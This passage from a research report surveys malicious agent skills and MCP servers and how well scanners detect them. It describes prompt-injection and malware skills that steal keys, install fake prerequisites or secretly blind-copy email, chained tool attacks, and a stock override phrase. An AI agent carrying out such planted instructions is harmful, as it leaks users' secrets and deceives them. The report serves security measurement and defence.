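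The other six malicious skills worked differently. Two were functioning Polymarket search tools with one harmful line deep in the code, which gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. One was a weather tool that sent the agent's settings file, which can contain passwords, to an outside address. The last three told traders to install a fake login program. Koi counted those three as a separate campaign, but the Mac commands it published for both campaigns contact the same server, so the same people may have been behind all 338.

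Koi kept scanning, and by 16 February it had found 824 malicious skills, with about 25 new kinds of lure, including fake security scanners. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share had fallen to 7.7% because ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills.

Later papers give higher shares. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco for over 800 malicious skills, and *SkillGate* (2026) cites a count of 1,184. Both put the share at roughly 20% of the registry, which implies totals of about 4,000 and 5,900 skills, but ClawHub was already much larger by mid-February. It hosted about 4,000 skills at the beginning of that month, so *SKILLLITE*'s share may divide a later count of malicious skills by an earlier count of all skills.

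In early February, OpenClaw's creator responded by adding a way for users to report skills on ClawHub. The registry then began screening skills with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and a second scanner called ClawScan, and it blocked downloads of skills flagged as malicious. In June it announced that NVIDIA would help with the screening. Unit 42 reports that the skills from the early campaigns are now gone or marked as malicious, though some later skills got past the checks.

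Removing a skill doesn't clean the computers that already ran it. Some of the fake updaters scheduled a recurring job that kept contacting the attackers' server after the user deleted the skill. Unit 42 found the campaign's infrastructure still active more than three months after the first reports.

### From suspicious patterns to confirmed attacks

Two other marketplaces, Skills.rest and SkillsMP, list skills they find by crawling public code on GitHub, so a skill can appear without its author submitting it. In an early study, Liu and others examined 31,132 skills that they collected from these two sites in December 2025. They found signs of at least one weakness in 26.1% of the skills and classed about one in twenty as likely malicious. But they read the skills without running them, so they couldn't tell deliberate abuse from a developer's mistake.

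A second study addressed this problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from the same two sites in January 2026 and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. They searched the skills' instructions and scripts for 14 patterns associated with attacks, using fixed rules and a language model. This left 4,287 candidates.
2. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network traffic and file access for up to 60 seconds. In 762 cases they saw something suspicious, such as a fake key leaving the container.
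3. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762. They counted a skill as malicious only if both considered that at least probable, which left 157.

Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools that do alarming things for good reasons, such as programs that test a company's defences. The sites removed all 157 malicious skills after the researchers reported them.

The researchers also labelled 632 "vulnerabilities" in these 157 skills, an average of four each. The word is confusing here because each one is a piece of an attack, such as collecting a password or sending it to an outside server, rather than an honest author's mistake. About 84% of them were in the SKILL.md file rather than in code. One email skill in a public marketplace told the agent to blind-copy messages to the attacker without asking the user's permission or mentioning it. Invariant Labs had demonstrated a similar attack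 in 2025.

Liu and colleagues call their count of 157 malicious skills a lower bound. To see what they had missed, they reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they hadn't confirmed and found that 1.9% were real attacks that needed more than one session to work. If that share holds for all 4,130, there were about 80 more malicious skills, which would raise the rate from 0.16% to 0.24%. Another 93.2% contained dormant triggers, conditions that the 60-second test never met. If all of those were malicious too, the rate would be about 4%. Many were probably harmless, but the study doesn't establish how many, so its upper limit is much less certain than its lower one.

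In June 2026, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, reported on a larger collection of 134,934 skills from LobeHub, ClawHub and Skills.sh. They used a small language model to find the five passages in each skill that most influenced it as instructions, then had a stronger model judge only those passages. Two of the researchers read 359 of the flagged skills in full and sorted them as follows:

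| Verdict | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious and disguised as something useful | 82 |
| Openly malicious, often by name | 49 |
| Security-testing tools with offensive uses | 80 |
| False alarms | 27 |
| Disputed between the reviewers | 121 |

The 82 disguised skills matter most, because a user could install one by mistake. Of these, 35 stole passwords or other secrets and 34 installed malware, so ClawHavoc's methods were also common elsewhere. One looked like a stock-analysis tool but sent all its requests through a server whose operator could read and change them.

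The 131 confirmed malicious skills make up 0.10% of the collection, or 0.19% if all the disputed cases are included. The researchers set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, and the same settings caught only about half of 21 malicious skills in a laboratory test. They also focused on instructions and largely left out attacks in separate scripts. The true rate is therefore probably higher than 0.10%, perhaps twice as high or more.

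### How 11.9% and 0.16% fit together

The rate Koi found on ClawHub is about 75 times the rate Liu and colleagues found on the two other sites. The table lists both rates alongside other audits from 2026.

| Audit | Skills examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious, in a researcher's judgement | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | Malicious, in Koi's continued scans | 824 (7.7%) |
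| Snyk, early February | 3,984 ever on ClawHub | Malicious, after manual review of some alerts | 76 (1.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues, January | 98,380 on two sites | Suspicious when run, and malicious to two reviewers | 157 (0.16%) |
| Etteib and colleagues, June | 134,934 on three sites | Flagged by a strict scan, and malicious to two reviewers | 131 (0.10%) |

A few attackers explain most of the gap. Without ClawHavoc, Koi would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. Liu and colleagues traced 85 of their 157 malicious skills to a single attacker. Without that attacker, they would have found 72 among 98,295, or 0.07%. Koi's rate would then be about three times theirs instead of 75 times, and differences in method could easily explain the remaining difference.

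ClawHub users were still in real danger at the time, since Koi's figure of 11.9% means that someone who picked a skill at random on 1 February had about a one in eight chance of picking a malicious one. But the figure describes one registry in one week, so it isn't a reliable estimate for skills in general. Liu and colleagues collected their skills in January from sites that didn't include ClawHub, so their study is very unlikely to have captured the campaign.

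The way skills enter a marketplace also affects the rate of malicious skills. Sites that crawl GitHub collect many skills that developers wrote for their own projects, which lowers the share that are malicious. On ClawHub, an attacker could upload dozens of skills directly to the place where OpenClaw's users looked for them.

Standards of proof matter almost as much. On the same two sites, Liu and others classed about 5% of skills as malicious from reading them alone. A month later, Liu and colleagues required suspicious behaviour and the agreement of two reviewers, and the share was 0.16%. The collection had tripled in between, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the stricter standard is the most likely reason for most of the thirtyfold drop.

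The two audits of ClawHub in early February differed for a simpler reason: Snyk's team didn't have time to review every skill its scanners flagged. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, report that the scanners raised critical alarms for 534 skills, or 13.4%, and that the team confirmed 76 as malicious. Koi's count of 341 lies between those two numbers, so the audits don't necessarily conflict.

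Scanner alarms can greatly overstate how many skills are malicious. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The researchers took 2,887 flagged cases from GitHub and checked whether each skill made sense as part of the project around it. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. This is a share of flagged cases, so it can't be compared with the rates in the table. The check may also be too lenient, because an attacker can write a project that matches the skill. ClawHub hosts its skills itself, so they may lack the GitHub project that the check needs.

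Audits also define "malicious" differently. Etteib and colleagues excluded 80 offensive security tools. Counting them would have raised the total to 211, or 0.16%, the same rate that Liu and colleagues found. Security professionals might install such tools on purpose, so excluding them seems right, but an audit that relied on automatic alarms could easily include them.

Duplicates can change both the count of malicious skills and the total. Holzbauer and colleagues downloaded about 296,000 skills from four sources, but only 238,180 were distinct. They identified copies by a hash, a short code computed from the content. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so an attacker can still inflate the count by giving each copy a new name. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted multiple versions of a skill once but counted copies under different names or authors separately.

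The share of malicious skills on ClawHub seems to have fallen. Etteib and colleagues confirmed 48 among the 30,228 skills they collected from it, or 0.16%, compared with the 7.7% Koi found in mid-February. Their strict threshold for confirmation accounts for some of the difference, but the registry's removals, screening and growth probably account for much of it.

### Many listings from a few attackers

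One attacker can publish many skills because copying a skill takes almost no effort. The largest attacker that Liu and colleagues found published 85 skills, each impersonating a different brand, across 15 industries. All 85 shared 26 identical lines, including an assurance that the user's credentials were never transmitted. In ClawHavoc, many skills differed only by a few random characters at the end of their names. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found more than 40 skills from one party that followed the same pattern.

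Counting accounts instead of skills wouldn't fully solve the problem, since an attacker can open several accounts. Etteib and colleagues found five groups of skills, 19 skills in all, that seemed to come from unrelated authors but used the same attacker's servers.

Such concentration can also distort conclusions about how attackers work. Liu and colleagues classed 110 of the malicious skills they found as "data thieves", which download and run outside code, and only 16 as "agent hijackers", which mainly override the agent's instructions. But their figures imply that at least 75 of the 110 data thieves came from the one large attacker, and at most 35 from everyone else. Among the other attackers' skills, ordinary malware was probably still more common than manipulation of the model, but by a much smaller margin than 110 to 16.

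Concentration helps defenders because a registry that recognizes a shared template can remove dozens of skills at once. Liu and colleagues think that checking new skills for similarity could have stopped the largest campaign in their data with very little effort. This method would do little against an attacker who publishes one carefully written skill.

### Weaknesses without malice

Weaknesses are much more common than malicious skills, but their measured rates depend even more on what researchers count. The 26.1% in the first study by Liu and others included any pattern that might be risky. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of ClawHub's skills fetched material from third parties, such as web pages or social media posts. Many of these skills need that material to work, but fetching it exposes them to prompt injection.

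Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, measured what a skill can do separately from whether its author seems hostile. In July and August 2026 they scanned 6,309 skills from ClawHub and SkillsMP, excluding the most popular ones and those that nobody used. The scan found evidence that half could run commands on the computer and that 13% could access credentials. Seven in ten had at least one such sensitive capability, but the scan flagged only about one in twenty as malicious or suspicious.

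Those verdicts on malice are provisional because human reviewers had not finished checking them. The capability figures describe how much damage a skill could do if something went wrong. Calling 70% of skills vulnerable would be misleading, because a skill can need these capabilities for legitimate work, such as reading files to back them up.

### Flaws in MCP servers

Audits of MCP servers have mostly looked for flaws outsiders could exploit, so they give no comparable rate of malicious servers. Three large studies from 2026 used different methods.

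Zhou, Zhang and colleagues searched two databases of internet-connected machines for remote MCP servers, contacted 28,715 candidates and confirmed 7,973 live servers (*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, May 2026). Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in. Another 29% relied on a fixed key, and 30.45% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password.

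A server without a login isn't necessarily dangerous, since a public weather service, for example, may not need one. The researchers checked a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one gave access to over 5,000 internal company records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. The company had intended the server for internal use and left out the login by mistake.

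The researchers then tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The most common flaws involved automatic registration, which lets a new client program register with a server without anyone approving it first. These flaws appeared on 96.6% of the servers. If a server handles registration carelessly, an attacker can register a malicious client and trick a user into authorizing it. Many of the flaws could expose private data or let an attacker take over an account.

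The finding that every server was flawed applies to a small and unusual group. Only 1,118 of the 2,428 servers with OAuth supported automatic registration, and the researchers excluded nearly 90% of those. Some of the excluded servers were duplicates, many didn't work, and 316 had strict company access controls. The best-protected servers may well have been among those excluded.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, went further by sending test inputs to live servers. In four rounds in July 2026, he found 640 working servers on the public internet and tested 414 of them. He checked 68 vulnerabilities by hand and reported them to the people responsible. One server inserted search terms directly into a database query, the same mistake the programmer could have made with her invoice number. Another would fetch any web address it received, including an internal one that might give an attacker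 the server's cloud credentials.

Padilla's best-known figure is that 91.8% of the tested servers had no OAuth, though some of these used keys or other credentials instead. In the one round for which he reports the number, 106 of 464 servers (23%) had tools that anyone could call without credentials. His sample was also biased toward open servers because he excluded those that answered his first contact with a login error. In Zhou and colleagues' larger sample, about 70% of servers had no OAuth.

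Padilla's tests also flagged 47 servers for possible tool poisoning. Some of the tests only looked for suspicious phrases, and he gives no error rate for them, so the results don't show that 11% of MCP servers are malicious. He worked alone and says other researchers should repeat the study.

The third study, from November, covered servers that Padilla couldn't reach, including those that run on a user's own computer. Zha and colleagues analysed the code of the 10,121 servers they had collected between April and July 2025. Their program used a language model to trace how an attacker's input could reach a dangerous operation, either within one tool or through several, then applied fixed checks to discard implausible results. It produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, of which 8,422 (31%) involved a chain of tools.

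To check the program's accuracy, the researchers took 100 servers and tried to reproduce all 150 reports about them on an isolated machine. They reproduced 124 (83%), including 19 of the 20 reports about chains. When they ran only the last tool in each of those 19 chains, the attack never worked, which is good evidence that the combination of tools made the attacks possible.

One attack chain involved a popular server for controlling a web browser. An attacker could get the agent to open his website, click a button for choosing a file and upload a private file from the user's computer. Each of these actions is normal for a browser tool. The vendor first said the problem was outside the project's security scope, but changed how the server handled uploads about two weeks later.

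Zha and colleagues warn against treating their total of 27,123 reports as a measure of prevalence. Multiplying it by the 83% confirmation rate would give about 22,000 real flaws, but the 100 servers behind that rate weren't fully typical. They averaged 1.5 reports each, compared with 2.7 across the whole collection. Servers with at least 50 tools produced 31% of all the chain reports but none of those that the researchers tested. Several reports can also describe the same defect.

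### Why listings and downloads don't count victims

None of these audits shows how many people attackers harmed. In ClawHavoc, a malicious skill could harm a user only if the user or agent also installed the fake prerequisite. Koi's account gives the number of malicious skills but not the number of infected computers.

Download counts don't reliably fill this gap. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can inflate them to make a skill look popular, and report seeing many malicious skills with substantial counts before ClawHub removed the skills. Some of those downloads could have come from the attackers, and others from researchers collecting skills for an audit. A count can also be too low if people get copies of a skill from somewhere else.

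Server counts have a similar problem because servers can disappear within days. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Many were probably experiments that nobody else used. Others may have reappeared at a new address with the same flaws, in which case a later count would treat them as new.

A single listing can also matter more than hundreds of others. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers a skill that makes an agent check the site every few hours and download new versions of its own instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the site's operator could change those instructions to take control of the agents of all its users, whom they number at 1.5 million, though they don't accuse the operator of any attack. An audit would count Moltbook's skill once and each of ClawHavoc's 335 skills separately, even if nobody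 had installed most of the 335.

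## Tests of automated vetting

Auditors can spend days debating a few hundred skills, so a registry that has to decide on hundreds of new ones every day needs scanners, programs that examine a skill and flag anything that looks wrong. In tests from 2026, most scanners had poor recall (the share of malicious skills they flagged), poor precision (the share of flagged skills that were malicious), or both. Their scores also depended heavily on which skills the testers had picked.

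### What each kind of scanner inspects

Antivirus services compare files with known malware. VirusTotal, which ClawHub adopted in February 2026, combines about seventy antivirus engines with services that rate web addresses. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), ClawHub computes a hash of each new skill and looks for a match in VirusTotal's database. This is a good way to catch a known trojan, but newly written harmful instructions in English will have no match in the database.

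Static scanners search a skill's text and code for suspicious patterns without running them. A rule might flag a command that downloads a program and runs it immediately, or code that reads saved passwords. Such rules are fast and give the same result every time. But they can also flag legitimate installers, which download and run programs too, and they may miss an attacker's request if it is written in plain English.

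A language model can read a skill's English instructions. VirusTotal's Code Insight feature uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to analyse the whole skill, starting with SKILL.md (VirusTotal, 2026). ClawHub automatically approves skills that Code Insight classifies as benign and puts a warning on those it classifies as suspicious. A VirusTotal result on ClawHub can therefore reflect a language model's analysis as well as antivirus signatures.

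NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, which ClawHub also runs, combines static rules with an optional language model. It checks each skill for 64 patterns and adds 50 points for a critical finding, 25 for high, 10 for medium and 5 for low. It multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains scripts, and advises against installing any skill that scores above 50.

Suppose the programmer turns her invoice tool into a skill with a script. The script reads the bookkeeper's key for the accounting service (25 points), sends it to that service to log in (10) and uses a library without specifying an exact version (5). If the rules catch all three, the total is 40, or 52 with the multiplier. SkillSpector would recommend that the bookkeeper not install the skill, even though it works exactly as described. The language model is meant to discard such findings, and NVIDIA reports a precision of about 87% for the scanner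 with the model switched on.

ClawHub passes all these results to ClawScan, where another language model reviews them along with the publisher and the skill's history. ClawScan then gives the registry's verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious.

### How often ClawHub's scanners agree

Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal, ClawHub's static rules and SkillSpector on 67,453 skills, using a snapshot from 31 May 2026. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half the registry, but 81.9% of those were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged just 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total. Holzbauer and colleagues had already found similarly low agreement among five scanners, which all agreed on only 33 skills.

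SkillSpector produced most of the flags, on 48.7% of all skills, compared with 7.7% for VirusTotal and 6.6% for the static rules. The scanners also differed in which skills they flagged:

| Registry's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Static rules flagged | SkillSpector flagged | Nobody flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
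| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

Of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, VirusTotal flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. SkillSpector flagged clean skills at almost five times the rate it flagged malicious ones.

Koc and colleagues attribute this to what the scanners inspect. Antivirus engines look for malware in the files that come with a skill, while SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. They conclude that a registry needs several layers of checks.

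This explanation is plausible but doesn't fully account for the 6.8%. NVIDIA says that SkillSpector's static stage scans every file in a skill and includes signatures of known malware, so it should have caught some of the same code. ClawHub may run SkillSpector more narrowly. The study also counts a missing result as no flag, so some of the malicious skills counted as unflagged may have had no SkillSpector result.

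OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts, so Koc and colleagues call them "silver" labels rather than ground truth. ClawScan also received the scanners' results before giving its verdicts, so VirusTotal's 72.8% may partly reflect ClawScan's reliance on VirusTotal. Some malicious verdicts concern policy rather than malware. One skill received a malicious verdict for openly helping agents evade websites' bot detection, which might not harm the person installing it.

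The authors also had a stake in the results. Two of the six work for the OpenClaw Foundation and the other four for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. Their conclusion that SkillSpector does a different job from an antivirus scanner suits NVIDIA. But they published the unflattering 6.8% figure and released the data, so other researchers can check their analysis.

A later study, *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgment. Two people with experience in software security labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. They flagged any skill with a definite problem that deserved human review, which is a much broader standard than malice.

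By that standard, a language-model scanner found 61% of the problem skills, VirusTotal 25% and static rules 22%. About half of VirusTotal's flags were correct. Among skills that no scanner flagged, an estimated 24% should have been flagged. These rates come from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive from March, so they may not hold for the whole registry. But they suggest that a clean result from all three scanners is weak evidence that a skill has no problems.

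### A benchmark of working attacks

Testing a scanner properly requires known malicious skills, few of which are public. In June 2026, Guo and colleagues presented a larger set, MalSkillBench, which has 3,944 malicious skills. They collected 703 from the wild, took 27 from the test suites of existing scanners and generated the other 3,214.

A version of a language model that no longer refused harmful requests generated each skill from an example of real malware or prompt injection and a harmless skill to disguise it in. A coding agent then loaded the new skill inside an isolated container while monitoring software recorded its files, programs and network connections. The skill entered the benchmark only if this record matched the intended attack or a second language model was confident that the attack had worked. Otherwise the first model got feedback and up to three more tries. Two researchers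 later checked 300 of the accepted skills and agreed with every label.

Running the skills provides much better evidence than finding a suspicious-looking text file, but that evidence is stronger for attacks in code than for attacks in prose. Code leaves traces such as a connection to an outside server, while an order to change the agent's goals may leave only the agent's reply, so a language model had to judge those cases. The researchers also counted prose attacks that the agent noticed and refused.

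They then tested ten scanners in twelve configurations on these skills and on 4,000 harmless ones:

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills flagged | False alarms among 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco, with model | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 620 |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 2,542 |
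| LLM Guard | Language model | 44.6% | 1,215 |
| Cisco, static | Rules | 35.6% | 384 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 82 |
| Sentry, static | Rules | 28.7% | 548 |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 |
| Panguard | Rules | 18.6% | 229 |
| SkillScan | Rules | 14.5% | 244 |
| Skill Security Scan | Rules | 8.7% | 858 |

The scanners that caught most of the malicious skills also flagged hundreds of harmless ones, and the two with the fewest false alarms missed more than 70% of the malicious skills. Skill Security Scan flagged harmless skills more than twice as often as malicious ones.

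Most scanners caught attacks in code more often than attacks in prose. AI-Infra-Guard, from the Chinese company Tencent, flagged 99.2% of the code attacks and 74.8% of the prose attacks. For Cisco's static rules, the figures were 46.9% and 18.7%. In Guo and colleagues' results, Sentry's full scanner caught 97.6% of the prose attacks, which doesn't match the statement in their abstract that even the strongest detector "collapses" on them.

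Malicious code is easier to detect than malicious text because it eventually has to do something specific, such as open a file or contact a server, and a rule can look for that. Whether a sentence is harmful often depends on the skill's purpose. "Always recommend this supplier" is normal in a skill that a supplier publishes for its own customers, but an attack in one that promises impartial comparisons. AI-Infra-Guard detected only 35.8% of the attacks that inserted biased or false content into the agent's answers.

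Existing scanners for other kinds of software didn't solve the problem either. Guo and colleagues tested eleven, some designed to detect malicious packages and others to detect prompt injection. One of them, Attention Tracker, flagged every skill, whether malicious or harmless. Combining two tools didn't help much. When an alarm from either tool was enough to flag a skill, the combinations with the highest recall also flagged most harmless skills. When both tools had to agree, the combinations with few false alarms missed nearly all the attacks. Layers of scanning can make up for each other's weaknesses only if there is a good way to decide between them when they disagree.

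### The score on real attacks

VirusTotal flagged 87.9% of the 703 skills from the wild, compared with 21.6% of the whole benchmark. Counting only the wild skills would move it from near the bottom of the table to near the top.

This is because attackers in the wild mostly did the same thing. About 87% of the wild skills delivered malware, usually through a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those, but only three of the 33 skills that stole passwords or keys. Two accounts had published 81% of the sample.

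*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) later removed exact duplicates from the 703 skills, leaving only 193, and confirmed 148 of these as malicious by its own stricter standard. The 87.9% therefore mostly measures how well VirusTotal recognizes a few campaigns that security companies had already reported. That recognition is useful if the same attackers return, but the figure is little evidence of how well VirusTotal would detect skills from other attackers.

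### Why rare attacks make flags unreliable

Half the skills in the benchmark are malicious, whereas almost none are in a real registry. This makes a huge difference to what a flag means. A scanner's precision is

*precision = malicious skills flagged ÷ (malicious skills flagged + harmless skills flagged)*

and even a small error rate produces many false alarms when there are many harmless skills.

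ClawHub has 67,453 skills, 206 of which have malicious verdicts. If those are the only malicious ones, the other 67,247 are harmless. VirusTotal flagged 4 of the 4,000 harmless skills in MalSkillBench, or 0.1%. At that rate, it would flag 67 harmless skills on ClawHub. The table compares the results for VirusTotal, at each of its two recall figures, with those for Sentry's full scanner, the best in the benchmark.

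| Scanner | Recall | False-alarm rate | Malicious skills found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, whole benchmark | 21.6% | 0.1% | 44 | 67 | 40% |
| VirusTotal, wild skills | 87.9% | 0.1% | 181 | 67 | 73% |
| Sentry, full | 98.4% | 23.4% | 203 | 15,753 | 1.3% |

VirusTotal's precision would fall from 99.5% in the benchmark to about 40% or 73% here, and Sentry's from 80.5% to 1.3%. A reviewer using Sentry's scanner would have to look at nearly 80 flagged skills to find one malicious one. The scanner would still find almost all malicious skills, but it couldn't be trusted to block skills automatically.

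### Why ClawHub's figures look so much worse

According to this calculation, VirusTotal should have flagged between 112 and 248 skills on ClawHub. It flagged 5,225, of which 150 had a malicious verdict. If the verdicts were right, VirusTotal's precision was 2.9%.

The most likely explanation for most of the gap is the broad definition of a flag. Koc and colleagues counted a skill as flagged if VirusTotal labeled it either suspicious or malicious. Xiong and Zhang used the same definition on listings from June and report 4,643 suspicious labels and 210 malicious ones. Counting only the malicious labels would bring VirusTotal's total within the range expected from the benchmark. That match could be a coincidence, since nobody has checked how many of those 210 skills are actually malicious.

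The benchmark's selection of harmless skills also favored VirusTotal. Guo and colleagues chose the most downloaded skills that had passed ClawHub's security screening, which includes VirusTotal, so VirusTotal had in effect already approved many of the skills it was tested on. Choosing popular skills was sensible because false alarms on them affect the most people, but the measured false-alarm rate of 0.1% is probably too low for the rest of the registry.

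Finally, the verdicts may be too lenient or too narrow. Of VirusTotal's 5,225 flags, 3,228 were on skills that ClawScan rated suspicious. If those flags were also correct, VirusTotal's precision would rise from 2.9% to 65%. Even so, VirusTotal flagged 1,847 skills that ClawScan rated clean, or 4.4% of all the clean skills. That is 44 times the false-alarm rate in the benchmark.

SkillSpector's results show a similar gap. In tests by Yang and colleagues (not the Yang who tested malicious skills on coding agents), SkillSpector flagged between 7% and 22% of harmless skills, depending on the settings. They also collected its reports on 84,560 real ClawHub skills, and it advised against installing 45.8% of them. Given how few malicious skills the audits confirmed, SkillSpector very likely raises many more false alarms on real skills than on test skills.

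### One scanner in five tests

Five teams have tested Cisco's skill scanner, and their results show how much a score depends on the test. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested it on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which has a similar name to Guo and colleagues' benchmark, used skills from sources reserved for the final test. Etteib and colleagues ran the scanner on 78 of the skills they had reviewed by hand.

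| Test | Setting | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | Rules and model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Rules | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Rules and model | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Default | 91% | 55% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | With model | 85% | 67% |
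| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Local analysis | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Etteib and colleagues | Not specified | 15% | 0% |

The results vary partly because the testers used different rules to turn the scanner's findings into a yes or no. Yang and colleagues counted a skill as blocked if it had a high- or critical-severity finding. *The Devil Wears Markdown* counted the alerts for the default setting and used the scanner's own safe-or-unsafe verdict when the model was on. Etteib and colleagues' sample is also unfair to Cisco because it consists of skills that their own method had flagged.

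Still, a buyer who saw only one of these rows could conclude that the scanner catches nearly everything or nearly nothing. The results also differ on whether a language model helps. Adding one greatly raised recall in two tests but made the scanner slightly worse at both jobs in *The Devil Wears Markdown*. Those two tests are much larger, so a language model probably does improve recall, but a registry should test a scanner on its own listings before relying on it.

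### Why scanners get skills wrong

In the most detailed study of automated vetting, reported in November 2026, Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven collections, then reviewed the errors by hand. The best scanner overall was skill-vetter, a set of instructions that makes a coding agent act as a reviewer. With Alibaba's Qwen3.6 model, it caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. ClawHub's own static rules flagged no harmless skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones.

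More than a third of the findings behind false alarms concerned access to passwords, keys or local files. One skill makes phone calls for its user through an online service. A scanner blocked it for sending the service's key to the service, which is how the skill logs in. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a library of skills for researchers, calls the same mistake a systematic false positive and advises readers to check a finding against the skill before acting on it.

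Other false alarms come from matching words without their context. The small company Workloft ran SkillSpector's static rules on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files, and got 276 findings of high or critical severity. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) reports that none was malicious. Some came from skills that quoted "ignore previous instructions" only to warn the agent against obeying it. The same rules blocked nine of ten malicious skills that the company had planted as a test. These results come from one company and only ten planted skills, but they match the pattern in the larger studies.

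When static rules missed an attack, they had mostly failed to detect the harmful part. Scanners with a language model often detected it but let the skill through anyway, which accounted for 64% to 90% of their misses, depending on the scanner. In 92 cases, skill-vetter detected malicious instructions but dismissed them because the skill's folder contained no code to carry them out. That reasoning would make sense for an ordinary program, but an agent can carry out a skill's instructions itself.

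Such errors are fairly easy to correct. Yang and colleagues added guidance to skill-vetter's instructions and tested the revised version on 150 harmless and 150 malicious skills they hadn't used before. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the average number of false alarms fell from 66 to 9 and the number of missed attacks from 11 to 6. The results were mixed on an unfamiliar benchmark with 154 malicious skills. DeepSeek-V4 missed 65 of them, down from 103, and GPT-5.4 missed 32, down from 52, but Qwen3.6 missed 114, slightly more than before.

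Language models can also give different answers to the same input. When the researchers ran each scanner three times with Qwen3.6 on one collection of real skills, SkillSpector changed its verdict on 57% of the skills and AI-Infra-Guard on 64%. The overall scores barely moved because the changes in each direction roughly cancelled out. The inconsistency is a bigger problem for a registry than it appears from the scores, since an attacker whose skill fails once might get it through on a second attempt.

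### Malicious skills that passed ClawHub's checks

In June 2026, Unit 42 reported five malicious skills that were still available on ClawHub between February and May, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were already screening the registry.

Two of the skills installed programs that steal data from Macs. They used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, which Koi had described publicly more than three months earlier. ClawHub had passed one and given no verdict on the other. A third skill delivered the same kind of malware but avoided detection by using unusually large files, which many scanners skip. Yang and colleagues found a related weakness in Cisco's scanner, which left some instructions out of the language model's analysis because they were too long.

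The other two skills exploited the agent's role as an adviser or buyer. One supposedly compared financial products but routed every recommendation through links that earned its publisher a commission, and the publisher could change the recommended products after installation. The other got agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in a scheme that let its operator buy a new token at the lowest price before the agents did. Neither skill needs malware, so an antivirus engine would have nothing to detect.

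OpenClaw removed all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. Five cases are too few to estimate what share of attacks ClawHub misses, and Unit 42's parent company sells products that protect against such skills. But ClawHub missed even a well-known attack. A registry could use a simple rule to search for the wording of a known fake prerequisite, so ClawHub had little excuse for missing the first two skills.

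### How much people can review

People could check the flags that unreliable scanners raise, but whether this is feasible depends on the scanner. At ten minutes per flag, one full-time reviewer would need more than two and a half years to check SkillSpector's 32,856 flags and about five months to check VirusTotal's 5,225. Checking VirusTotal's 210 malicious labels would take less than a week.

Ten minutes may also be too little time for a review. The two reviewers in Etteib and colleagues' audit still disagreed on a third of the flagged skills when they finished. Many skills can be useful or harmful depending on who installs them, and reading them for longer won't necessarily settle which they are.

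User feedback doesn't make up for what automated vetting misses. Xiong and Zhang report that ClawHub's listings nearly doubled in 91 days in the spring of 2026, and that by June 78% of them had neither a star nor a comment. The bookkeeper will usually find no public feedback on a listing from anyone outside the registry.

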